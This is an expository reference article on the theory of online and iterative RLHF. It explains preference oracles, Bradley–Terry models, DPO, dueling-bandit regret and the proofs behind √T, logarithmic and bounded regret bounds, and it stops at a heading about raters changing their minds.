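# Fixed preference oracles in the regret guarantees of online and iterative RLHF

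## What is a preference oracle, and what does a regret guarantee promise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the one they prefer, and a training algorithm then makes responses like it more likely. Developers ask for comparisons rather than scores because raters find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one accurately, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues note in *RLHF Workflow* (2024).

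In offline RLHF, the developer gathers all the comparisons before training. In online RLHF, the developer trains the model a little, asks raters to compare its new responses, and trains again. This is worth the extra work because training moves the model away from the responses that raters have already compared, and those comparisons become a poor guide to the new responses. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic in which the trained model's responses were, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as likely under that model as under the starting model.

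Theorems now give upper bounds on the number of comparisons that online RLHF needs. Proving such a bound requires a mathematical model of the rater, usually a *preference oracle*, which is a function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns a random vote, with a set probability for each response. Almost all of the theorems assume that these probabilities stay the same from the first comparison to the last.

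### The online loop

The theory treats the language model as a *policy*, written π, where π(a|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response a. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, lay out round t of online RLHF roughly like this:

1. A prompt x arrives at random from a fixed distribution of prompts.
2. The current policy π_t produces two responses, a¹ and a².
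3. The rater votes: y = 1 for the first response, y = 0 for the second.
4. The algorithm adds the comparison to its dataset and refits a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, to everything in the dataset.
5. The algorithm computes the policy that does best under the refitted scores. That policy becomes π_{t+1}.

Versions differ mainly in where the second response comes from. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes it from the starting model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) can take it from a separate "enhancer" policy, chosen because comparisons with it are informative. In the step 4 refit, the algorithm nearly always looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, giving old and new votes equal weight. "Pooling" below refers to this equal weighting.

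Practitioners rarely update a large model after every vote. Iterative DPO, the common practical version, runs a few rounds with a very large batch of comparisons in each. (DPO, direct preference optimization, merges steps 4 and 5 by fitting the policy directly to the votes.) Dong and colleagues ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. For each prompt, the current model wrote 16 responses, and the best and worst became one comparison. Before each new round, they ran DPO on all the comparisons gathered so far.

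In that experiment, a reward model trained beforehand on public preference data did the ranking because human feedback was too expensive. A frozen reward model is a fixed oracle, so the theory's assumption held by construction. The assumption isn't guaranteed to hold for people, whose votes take calendar time to collect. Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic and Meta typically repeated the cycle weekly, sending new models to crowdworkers each time, and that Meta kept 1.5 million older open-source comparisons in the training mix for LLaMA 2 throughout.

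### An oracle with no clock

Dong and colleagues define the oracle in one line:

$$\mathbb{P}:\mathcal{X}\times\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{A}\to[0,1],\qquad y\sim\mathrm{Ber}\big(\mathbb{P}(a^1\succ a^2\mid x,a^1,a^2)\big).$$

Here 𝒳 is the set of prompts, 𝒜 is the set of responses, and Ber(p) is a coin toss that lands on 1 with probability p. The policy and dataset in the loop have a subscript t, but the oracle doesn't. If the algorithm queries the oracle on the same prompt and the same two responses in rounds 1 and 100,000, the coin has the same bias both times.

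Wu and colleagues use the same definition. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) defines the oracle as a function that again takes only a prompt and two responses, but outputs the vote itself. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) uses one underlying reward function for all T rounds. In these definitions, the only sign that the oracle is assumed to be fixed is that the function has no subscript for the round. The older literature on learning from comparisons is more explicit. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) states that the vote distributions are "stationary and independent, both across actions and iterations".

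With a stationary oracle, raters can still be noisy and disagree. A different person can answer every time, provided that each one comes at random from the same population. Most of *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) formalizes this case by giving each round its own table of preferences, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Stationarity excludes a change in that distribution, whether because people change their minds or because the developer hires different people.

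Most RLHF theory adds more structure, in the form of the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that every response has a true reward r\*(x,a) and that

$$\mathbb{P}(a^1\succ a^2\mid x,a^1,a^2)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,a^1)-r^*(x,a^2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. If their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward has about a 73% chance of winning, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Wu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both restrict rewards to the range from 0 to 1, so in their Bradley–Terry settings no response has more than about a 73% chance of beating another. These chances depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them and can't be detected from any number of votes.

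The goal is not simply the highest reward. A model that did nothing but maximise a safety score, to take an example from Xiong and colleagues, would tend to refuse every question. The standard target is therefore the *KL-regularised objective*, expected reward minus a charge for moving away from a reference model (usually the model as it stood before RLHF):

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,r^*(x,a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

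KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price. The notation is a trap for anyone reading across papers: Wu and colleagues write η for 1/β, while Xiong and colleagues and Dong and colleagues use η for β itself. The policy that maximises J has a closed form,

$$\pi^*(a|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)\,\exp\big(r^*(x,a)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

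with Z(x) a normalising constant. The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward responses, more steeply when β is small.

DPO comes from reading this formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives β log(π\*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. Each vote for a response a⁺ over a response a⁻ then contributes

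$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-|x)}\right)$$

to a loss that the developer can minimise over policies, with no separate reward model. None of these formulas contains a t. One r\* means one π\*, and the whole theory concerns how fast a learner closes in on it.

### The same problem with K options

Without prompts, and with only K fixed responses to choose from, the problem becomes the *dueling bandit*, which Xiong and colleagues describe as a simplified setting within RLHF. Each round, the learner picks two responses and sees which one wins. A K-by-K table P holds the probabilities, where P(i,j) is the chance that response i beats response j. This setting matters here because theorists worked out the consequences of changing preferences in it first.

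Without rewards, "best" needs a definition. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. There may not be one. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C as follows:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If each question goes to one of the three raters at random, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each rater is consistent, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, since it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, under its assumptions, a reward model can capture a set of preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle.

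Dudík and colleagues avoid the problem by randomising. A *von Neumann winner* is a random choice among the options that wins at least half the time against every option. In the example, choosing A, B or C with probability one third each is a von Neumann winner. Against A, this mixture ties when it picks A, usually loses when it picks B and usually wins when it picks C, which averages to exactly one half. Such a winner always exists because P defines a zero-sum game in which two players each name an option. The game is symmetric, so neither player has an advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a mixed strategy that at least breaks even on average. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is also the only von Neumann winner. Wu and colleagues extend the idea to language models by adding KL penalties for both players, and the equilibrium of the resulting game, the Nash policy, replaces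 π\*.

### Regret, and how it becomes a number of comparisons

*Regret* is the learner's total shortfall over the run against some *comparator*, the policy or response that serves as the standard. In online RLHF under Bradley–Terry it is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big].$$

In the dueling bandit, the regret for each round is the average shortfall of the two chosen options relative to the best one, so it is zero only when the learner compares the best option with itself. RLHF definitions are sometimes more lenient. Wu and colleagues count only the regret of the policy that produces the first response, so regret figures from the two literatures are not directly comparable.

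A regret bound leads to a claim about *sample complexity*, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy. The argument, which Chen and colleagues give for reinforcement learning in general, is short. Suppose expected regret after T rounds is at most C√T. Pick one of the T policies the learner has used, uniformly at random. Its expected shortfall is the average regret,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}(T)]}{T}\le\frac{C}{\sqrt{T}},$$

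which drops to ε once T reaches C²/ε². With one comparison per round, that is about 1/ε² comparisons, times a constant that depends on the size of the problem. Halving the error costs four times as many votes. Markov's inequality turns the statement about the average into one about a single draw: with probability at least 1−δ, the chosen policy falls short by no more than C/(δ√T).

If regret grows only like log T, as in the theorems of Wu and colleagues, the same division gives a better rate of roughly 1/ε comparisons. The bound also depends on how regret is measured. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses a measure whose positive values cannot be arbitrarily small, and its total regret stays below a constant however long the run.

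The averaging step requires J to be the same function in every round, because a policy that came within ε of the best in round 500 must still be within ε of the best when the developer deploys it.

### Why the comparator matters

Once preferences can move, the table needs a subscript, P_t, and regret splits in two. Write a_t and b_t for the options the learner picks in round t. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, define

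$$\mathrm{SR}_T=\max_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tfrac12\big[P_t(i,a_t)+P_t(i,b_t)-1\big],$$

$$\mathrm{DR}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tfrac12\big[P_t(i_t,a_t)+P_t(i_t,b_t)-1\big].$$

*Static regret* compares the learner with the single option that would have done best over the whole period. *Dynamic regret* compares it with an option i_t that may change every round, usually the best one for that round's preferences. In RLHF with a stationary oracle, the two are the same because the best policy for each round is always π\*.

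*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives a two-option example in which the two differ. Option 1 always beats option 2 in the first half of the run, and always loses to it in the second half, as might happen if raters wanted long answers until the midpoint and short ones afterwards. Suppose a learner plays option 1 against itself in every round and ignores the votes.

Its static regret is about zero. It always played option 1, so it lost nothing relative to that option. Compared with option 2, it was ahead by ½ per round in the first half and behind by ½ per round in the second, for a net difference of zero. Its dynamic regret is ½ per round throughout the second half, which totals 2,500 over a run of 10,000 rounds (calculated for this reference from the paper's definitions). The average over the whole run is ¼ per round and stays the same however long the run is.

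By the same calculation, a learner that switches to option 2 at the midpoint has zero dynamic regret and a static regret of −2,500, since it beats any fixed choice. A theorem that caps static regret at some multiple of √T holds for both learners, so it can't be used to distinguish the one that followed the raters from the one that ignored them.

How much dynamic regret a learner must suffer depends on how much the preferences move, and Saha and Gupta measure that in two ways:

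$$S=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbf{1}[P_t\neq P_{t-1}],\qquad V_T=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max_{i,j}\big|P_t(i,j)-P_{t-1}(i,j)\big|.$$

S counts the rounds in which anything in the table changes. V_T adds up the sizes of those changes, measuring each by the entry that changes most. The midpoint reversal has S = 1 and V_T = 1. If a single pair's vote probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in 200 equal steps, S is 200 but V_T is only 0.2, so S suits sudden breaks and V_T suits slow drift. Both can overstate the difficulty. Kleine Buening and Saha describe three options where the first always wins 55% of its duels and the other two swap places every round. S and V_T are then both about as large as T, although the best choice never changes. They propose counting only the changes of Condorcet winner, written S^CW.

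If preferences can change without restriction, an adversary can respond to any pair the learner picks with a preference table under which at least one of the two loses badly, so dynamic regret grows in proportion to T for every algorithm. A useful bound on dynamic regret therefore has to include S, V_T or a similar measure of how much preferences change, and it weakens as that measure grows.

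## What do the guarantees for online RLHF and iterative DPO say, and how are they proved?

With a stationary oracle, S and V_T are both zero, so it remains only to bound how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, T. Between 2023 and 2026, the proved rates for online RLHF improved from √T to log T and then, for a narrower measure of regret, to a constant. Some of the later results also use a different kind of feedback or definition of regret, so they can't be ranked by their dependence on T alone.

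### The √T results of 2023 and 2024

Xiong and colleagues gave the first provably efficient algorithm for online RLHF with the KL-regularised objective. They assume a linear reward, meaning that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known numerical features of the prompt and response, with unknown weights. In each round, the algorithm fits the weights to all the votes so far by maximum likelihood. The first response comes from the main agent, the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective under the fitted reward. The second comes from the enhancer, the policy that differs most from the main agent in directions that past comparisons have covered poorly, within a limit on its KL divergence from the main agent.

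Their proof uses a counting argument that most later work uses in more general forms. The algorithm can estimate how well a candidate reward fits past comparisons, but regret depends on how well it predicts new ones. In the linear case, the ratio between new error and past error is large only when a new comparison points in a direction that few past comparisons share. Each such comparison adds data in that direction, which limits how often the ratio can be large. By the lemma that Xiong and colleagues cite, the ratio can exceed ½ at most about 23d times, where d is the number of features, under a standard scaling of the features. With ten features that is 228 times, however long the run (calculated for this reference).

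In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) list the sample complexity of this method as d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, but they omit a further factor, exponential in 1/β, that comes from learning from preferences instead of numerical scores.

The enhancer requires an explicit estimate of uncertainty, which is very hard to compute for a large neural network. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid it by biasing the reward fit. Their method, VPO, samples both responses from the current policy and then chooses the reward function r that minimises

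$$\ell(r,\mathcal{D}_t)-\alpha\,\max_{\pi}J(r,\pi),$$

where ℓ is the negative log-likelihood of all the votes so far, J(r,π) is the KL-regularised objective computed with r, and α sets the strength of the bias. Among reward functions that explain the votes about equally well, VPO favours one under which some policy would score very highly. If that reward function is right, the policy does well. If it is wrong, the next votes help to correct it. Reinforcement learning theorists call this principle *optimism in the face of uncertainty*.

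Adding a positive constant to every reward doesn't affect the votes, but it raises the maximum of J, so the bias term could grow without limit. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward under a fixed "calibration" policy to be zero.

For linear rewards with weights of length at most C, they prove that regret is at most of order

$$e^{2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\,d\,T},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the largest ratio between the calibration policy's probabilities and the reference model's. Collecting M comparisons per round divides the bound by √M. The exponential factor is the weak point: with C = 1 it is about 20 at β = 1 but about 163,000 at β = 0.1 (calculated for this reference).

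### XPO: adding exploration to DPO

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary online DPO can need a number of rounds exponential in 1/β. Its example has no prompts and two responses, and the reference model gives the better response a tiny probability. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005 (calculated for this reference).

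The failure occurs because online DPO samples from its own policy, which starts at the reference model. The better response may therefore never appear, and raters can't vote for it. Xie and colleagues note that the same conclusion holds for iterative and offline DPO.

Their remedy, XPO, makes two changes. The current policy π_t writes one response, a_i in round i, and the reference model writes the other, ã_i. Sampling both from the current policy can make the algorithm explore too little when β is small, even if the reference model itself covers the good responses. XPO then adds one term to the DPO loss:

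$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big\{\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde a_i|x_i)-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi(a_i^+|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^+|x_i)}-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi(a_i^-|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^-|x_i)}\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here Π is the class of policies that the algorithm searches. The sum with σ is the usual DPO loss on all the votes so far. The sum with α pushes probability away from responses that the reference model already produces. To see why this is a form of optimism, recall the relation between policy and reward behind DPO:

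$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)}=r^*(x,a)-V^*(x),\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\log Z(x).$$

V\*(x) is the highest KL-regularised value that any policy can reach on prompt x. Every other policy can also serve as a model of the rewards, with its own implied value. Votes only give information about differences between rewards, so the implied value is partly undetermined when data are scarce. A policy that gives less probability to the reference model's typical responses implies a higher value, because its implied rewards are higher for other responses.

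#### The theorem

Votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and R_max. Xie and colleagues assume *realizability*, meaning that the best policy π\* belongs to Π. They also assume that |log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds V_max/β for any policy in Π. The difficulty of exploration enters through the *coverability coefficient*,

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)=\inf_{\mu}\,\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\sup_{x,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(x,a)}{\mu(x,a)},$$

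where d^π(x,a) is the probability that prompt x arrives and policy π answers it with a, and μ can be any distribution over prompts and responses. A small coefficient means that one well-chosen distribution would represent what every policy in the class does. The algorithm doesn't need to know that distribution.

The coefficient can also be computed by taking the highest probability that any policy in Π gives to each response to a prompt, summing over responses, and averaging over prompts (derived for this reference). With only two responses, the sum can't exceed 2, so coverability is small even in the example where online DPO fails.

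With α set appropriately, the policy π̂ that XPO returns after T comparisons satisfies, with probability at least 1−δ,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}},$$

where ≲ leaves out a constant and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Setting the right-hand side to ε gives a sample complexity of about C_cov·log|Π|/ε², with no factor of exp(1/β). The proof covers token-by-token generation as well as whole responses, and the guarantee also holds when the algorithm collects a large batch between updates, as iterative DPO does.

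The short formula omits the squared reward-range factor, which contains e^(4R_max). This exponential is about 55 when R_max is 1 and about 163,000 when R_max is 3 (calculated for this reference). It arises because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large reward differences, so if one response almost always wins, it takes many votes to learn how much better it is. Xie and colleagues called this exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* later replaced it with a polynomial one.

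The log|Π| term is also large for real models. If every setting of 7 billion 16-bit weights counts as a separate policy, log|Π| is about 78 billion. At ε = 0.1, the formula then gives nearly 8 trillion comparisons, multiplied by C_cov (calculated for this reference). Dong and colleagues used 60,000 prompts in the experiment described earlier. The theorem is useful for seeing how the required number of comparisons scales with ε and coverage, but not for setting a labelling budget.

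The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm finds the exact minimum of its non-convex objective. Xie and colleagues expect this to become harder as β shrinks. In a proof-of-concept experiment, their algorithm matched DPO variants that explore passively or heuristically, and it used significantly less preference data.

### How the XPO proof works

The proof treats each policy as a reward model and measures how wrong it is. For two responses a and ã to the same prompt, let

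$$e_\pi(x,a,\tilde a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tilde a|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde a|x)}-\big[r^*(x,a)-r^*(x,\tilde a)\big].$$

This is the reward difference that the policy implies, minus the true one. For π\* it is zero on every pair, because V\*(x) cancels.

**1. Regret decomposition.** The shortfall of the current policy splits exactly into two parts:

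$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\beta\log\pi_t(\tilde a|x)-\beta\log\pi^*(\tilde a|x)\big]}_{\text{value gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t,\,\tilde a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e_{\pi_t}(x,a,\tilde a)\big]}_{\text{prediction error}}.$$

The optimism term in the XPO objective reduces the value gap. The prediction error is harder to control because it concerns responses from π_t, and the algorithm chose π_t before it had any votes on those responses.

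**2. From past data to the current policy.** Let μ_t be the distribution of past comparisons, in which one of the earlier policies, picked at random, writes the first response and the reference model writes the second. Coverability gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e_{\pi_t}]\;\lesssim\;\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\mu_t}\big[e_{\pi_t}^2\big].$$

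A policy can be accurate on past comparisons but wrong about its own responses only if those responses were rare in the past, and sampling them makes them less rare. For each round, Xie and colleagues take the ratio of the squared error on new responses to the accumulated squared error on old ones. They show that these ratios, with a floor on the denominator, sum to at most order C_cov·log T over the whole run. This bound plays the same role as the counting argument for linear rewards.

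**3. Zero loss for the best policy.** Combine the value gap and the squared error on past data into one criterion:

$$\Psi_t(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\beta\log\pi-\beta\log\pi^*\big]+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_t}\big[e_\pi^2\big].$$

The average regret is then at most of order (α/β)·C_cov plus the average of Ψ_t(π_t). Since π\* has no prediction error on any pair, Ψ_t(π\*) is zero in every round, regardless of what the earlier policies sampled. A learner that could minimise Ψ_t directly would therefore always achieve a value of at most zero. This step requires all the votes in the history to come from one reward function, and the next section covers the case where they don't.

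**4. Concentration of the pooled loss.** The learner can't compute Ψ_t, which contains the unknown r\*. It minimises an estimate made from votes, namely the XPO objective. The past responses are not independent, because each policy depends on earlier votes. But given the history, each new vote is still a random draw with the oracle's probabilities, and concentration inequalities for such sequences show that the estimate stays close to its target for all policies in Π at once. Converting the loss on votes into squared reward error brings in the exponential reward-range factor. Up to such factors,

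$$\Psi_t(\pi_t)\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\log|\Pi|}{t}+\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{t}}.$$

A larger α increases the coverability term from step 2 and decreases the statistical term here. Setting α proportional to 1/√T balances the two and gives an average regret of order √(C_cov·log|Π|/T).

**5. Choice of the best iterate.** At least one of the policies XPO produces must be as good as their average. XPO returns the one with the highest J, which Xie and colleagues suggest finding with validation data. The T comparisons in the theorem don't include any votes used for validation. The validation must also measure the same J as the training rounds.

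### Why KL regularisation gives a faster rate

XPO's proof bounds regret by the prediction error itself. Zhao and colleagues observed that regret under the KL-regularised objective depends on the square of the reward error, an advantage that analyses like this one don't use.

The quickest way to see this is an identity that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* states for any fitted reward R̂ and the policy π_R̂ that is optimal for it:

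$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\hat R})=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\hat R}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

KL divergence between two nearby distributions is quadratic in the distance between them. Expanding it for a small error Δ = R̂ − r\* gives (derived for this reference)

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\hat R})\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi^*}\big[\Delta(x,a)\big].$$

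Suppose two responses have equal true rewards and equal reference probabilities, and β = 0.1. If the fitted reward overrates one of them by 0.02, the policy chooses it 55% of the time and loses about 0.0005. Halving the error to 0.01 reduces the loss to about 0.000125, a quarter as much (calculated for this reference).

A learner without regularisation always picks the response with the higher fitted reward. If one response is 0.019 worse than the other but its fitted reward is 0.02 too high, the learner picks it and loses 0.019. Halving all these numbers only halves the loss. The regularised case differs because the objective is smooth and flat at the best policy, so a small change in the policy barely lowers it. Without regularisation, the best policy is usually at a corner of the set of policies, and the objective falls at a constant rate as the policy moves away from it.

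This difference changes the rate. After t rounds, the typical error in a fitted reward is of order 1/√t. Over T rounds, the sum of these errors grows like √T, while the sum of their squares grows like log T. For 10,000 rounds, adding 1/√t gives about 199 and adding 1/t gives about 10 (calculated for this reference).

Zhao and colleagues turn this into a theorem for an algorithm called KL-UCB. It fits a reward function to all past data by least squares and adds a bonus to responses whose reward is still uncertain. It then plays the best regularised policy for the total. They assume that the true reward lies in a class of N functions with values from 0 to 1. Their measure of the class's complexity is its *eluder dimension*, d_R, which captures how often new data can still surprise a learner that fits the old data well. With probability at least 1−δ,

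$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,d_{\mathcal R}\,\log(NT/\delta)\Big).$$

The proof treats the regret of a round as a function of the reward estimate behind its policy. The slope of this function is zero at the true reward and proportional to the estimate's error elsewhere. By the mean value theorem, regret is a slope times an error, so it is a product of two errors. The slope also contains a term of the opposite sign. With high probability, the bonus keeps the estimate above the true reward everywhere, so this term can only lower the regret and the proof can drop it. Total regret is then at most 4/β times the sum of the squared bonuses, and the eluder dimension bounds that sum.

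The implied sample complexity is about d_R·log N/(βε), compared with 1/ε² for the earlier methods. Ignoring constants, this is an improvement only when ε is smaller than β. At β = 0.05, the new rate requires a fifth as many samples when ε = 0.01, but the older rate is better when ε = 0.1 (calculated for this reference).

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* had already reached a 1/ε rate in 2024, but it needed a strong assumption about how well the data cover the possible responses. KL-UCB doesn't need this assumption, but it learns from a noisy numerical score for each response, and Zhao and colleagues only remark that known techniques would extend the result to comparisons.

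### Logarithmic regret without a bonus

Wu and colleagues proved the logarithmic rate for votes without using optimism. Their algorithm fits a Bradley–Terry reward to all the votes by maximum likelihood, then plays the best regularised policy for that reward. They call this greedy sampling, although the policy still chooses its responses at random.

The reason it works is a bound on how far any sensible policy can be from the reference model. With rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that is optimal for some reward function satisfies

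$$e^{-1/\beta}\le\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)}\le e^{1/\beta}.$$

No such policy can abandon a response that the reference model produces, or rely on one that the reference model almost never produces. Samples from the reference model therefore cover everything that a candidate policy might do, and the algorithm takes its second response from there in every round. The proof uses the ratio bound to convert errors under any candidate policy into errors under the reference model. It then sums their squares, as in the analysis of KL-UCB. Under realizability, the result is

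$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\big(e^{1/\beta}\,d_{\mathrm{BT}}\,\log(NT/\delta)\big),$$

where d_BT is an eluder dimension for reward differences. Wu and colleagues prove the same rate without the Bradley–Terry assumption, for the Nash policy, which a later section takes up.

The conversion introduces a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 2.7 × 10^43 at β = 0.01 (calculated for this reference). Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO, which also has no exploration bonus, can fail. This does not contradict the efficiency guarantee for greedy sampling, because the failures occur at small β, where the factor makes the greedy bound too large to rule out poor performance in any realistic run.

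Wu and colleagues' simulations used six responses, five-dimensional prompts and β = 1. Greedy sampling did about as well as the optimistic methods, though its regret was slightly higher as the run went on. The extra factor is only 2.7 at that β, so the simulations don't show how greedy sampling performs when β is small.

### Bounded regret for the top-ranked response

All the bounds so far score the policy as a whole, including the probability it gives to mediocre responses. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* scores only the response that the fitted reward ranks first. Its *temperature-zero regret* in one round is

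$$\mathcal{G}(\hat R)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[r^*(x,a^*(x))-r^*(x,\hat a(x))\big],$$

where a\*(x) is the truly best response to prompt x and â(x) is the one that R̂ ranks highest. There is no KL term. This is a natural measure when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several candidate answers. The learner still samples from its randomised policy to collect votes, and the measure ignores how good those samples are.

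The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to a compact class of reward functions that are continuous in the response. It also assumes that, for every reward function in the class and almost every prompt, the best response's reward exceeds the second-best's by at least a fixed positive margin Δ_min. Under these assumptions, total expected temperature-zero regret stays below a constant that does not depend on the length of the run.

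The margin produces this result in three steps:

1. If two reward functions differ by less than Δ_min/2 everywhere, they rank the same response first. Compactness then implies that one-round regret is either zero or at least some fixed positive amount.
2. A reward function that ranks the wrong response first must also predict votes worse than the true one, by at least a fixed amount per vote.
3. The probability that such a function still fits the pooled votes best after t rounds therefore falls exponentially in t. Expected regret in round t is at most this probability times the largest possible loss, and the sum of exponentially shrinking terms is finite.

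The same run can thus have logarithmic KL-regularised regret and bounded temperature-zero regret, because small errors in the fitted reward keep distorting the policy's probabilities long after it ranks the best response first. The bound also applies to exact online DPO, because with paired responses its loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss for the corresponding reward function.

The constant can be very large. With β = 1, rewards between −1 and 1, and wrong reward functions that predict each vote worse by 0.1 on average, the bound is more than 280 million times the largest loss possible in one round (calculated for this reference). It is therefore uninformative for runs of fewer than 280 million rounds. But in the paper's simulation, which had six responses and a gap of at least 0.27 between the best two for every prompt, one-round regret was essentially zero well before round 100.

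The margin condition also makes the theorem trivial for connected classes, in which a path of small changes leads from any reward function to any other, as when weights can vary continuously over a range. By step 1, no small change can alter the top-ranked response, so all functions in such a class have the same best response to almost every prompt, and there is nothing to learn (an argument made for this reference). The theorem is informative only for classes with gaps between their members, such as a finite list of candidates. The class used in the simulation violates the condition, as the paper acknowledges, because it includes a reward function under which all responses tie.

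### The results side by side

In the table, d is the number of features or the eluder dimension, and N is the number of candidate policies or reward functions. The bounds leave out constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Result | Bound | What the regret measures | Where the proof assumes a fixed oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | d²/ε² comparisons, times a factor exponential in 1/β | KL-regularised shortfall of the main agent | One set of reward weights generates the votes in every batch |
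| Cen and colleagues | Regret e^(2C+C/β)·√(κdT) | KL-regularised shortfall, summed over rounds | One true reward appears in the pooled likelihood and in the comparator |
| Xie and colleagues | C_cov·log N/ε² comparisons, times (V_max+R_max)²·e^(4R_max) | KL-regularised shortfall of the best iterate | π\* has zero error on all past data, and J is the same at validation |
| Zhao and colleagues | Regret (d/β)·log(NT) | KL-regularised shortfall, summed over rounds, with numerical scores as feedback | One reward function generates all the scores in the least-squares fit |
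| Wu and colleagues | Regret e^(1/β)·d·log(NT) | KL-regularised shortfall of the policy that writes the first response | One reward function generates all the votes in the maximum-likelihood fit |
| *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* | Regret below a constant | Shortfall of the top-ranked response, with no KL term | Each new vote is further evidence against the same wrong reward functions |

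## Which steps fail when raters change their minds during collection?

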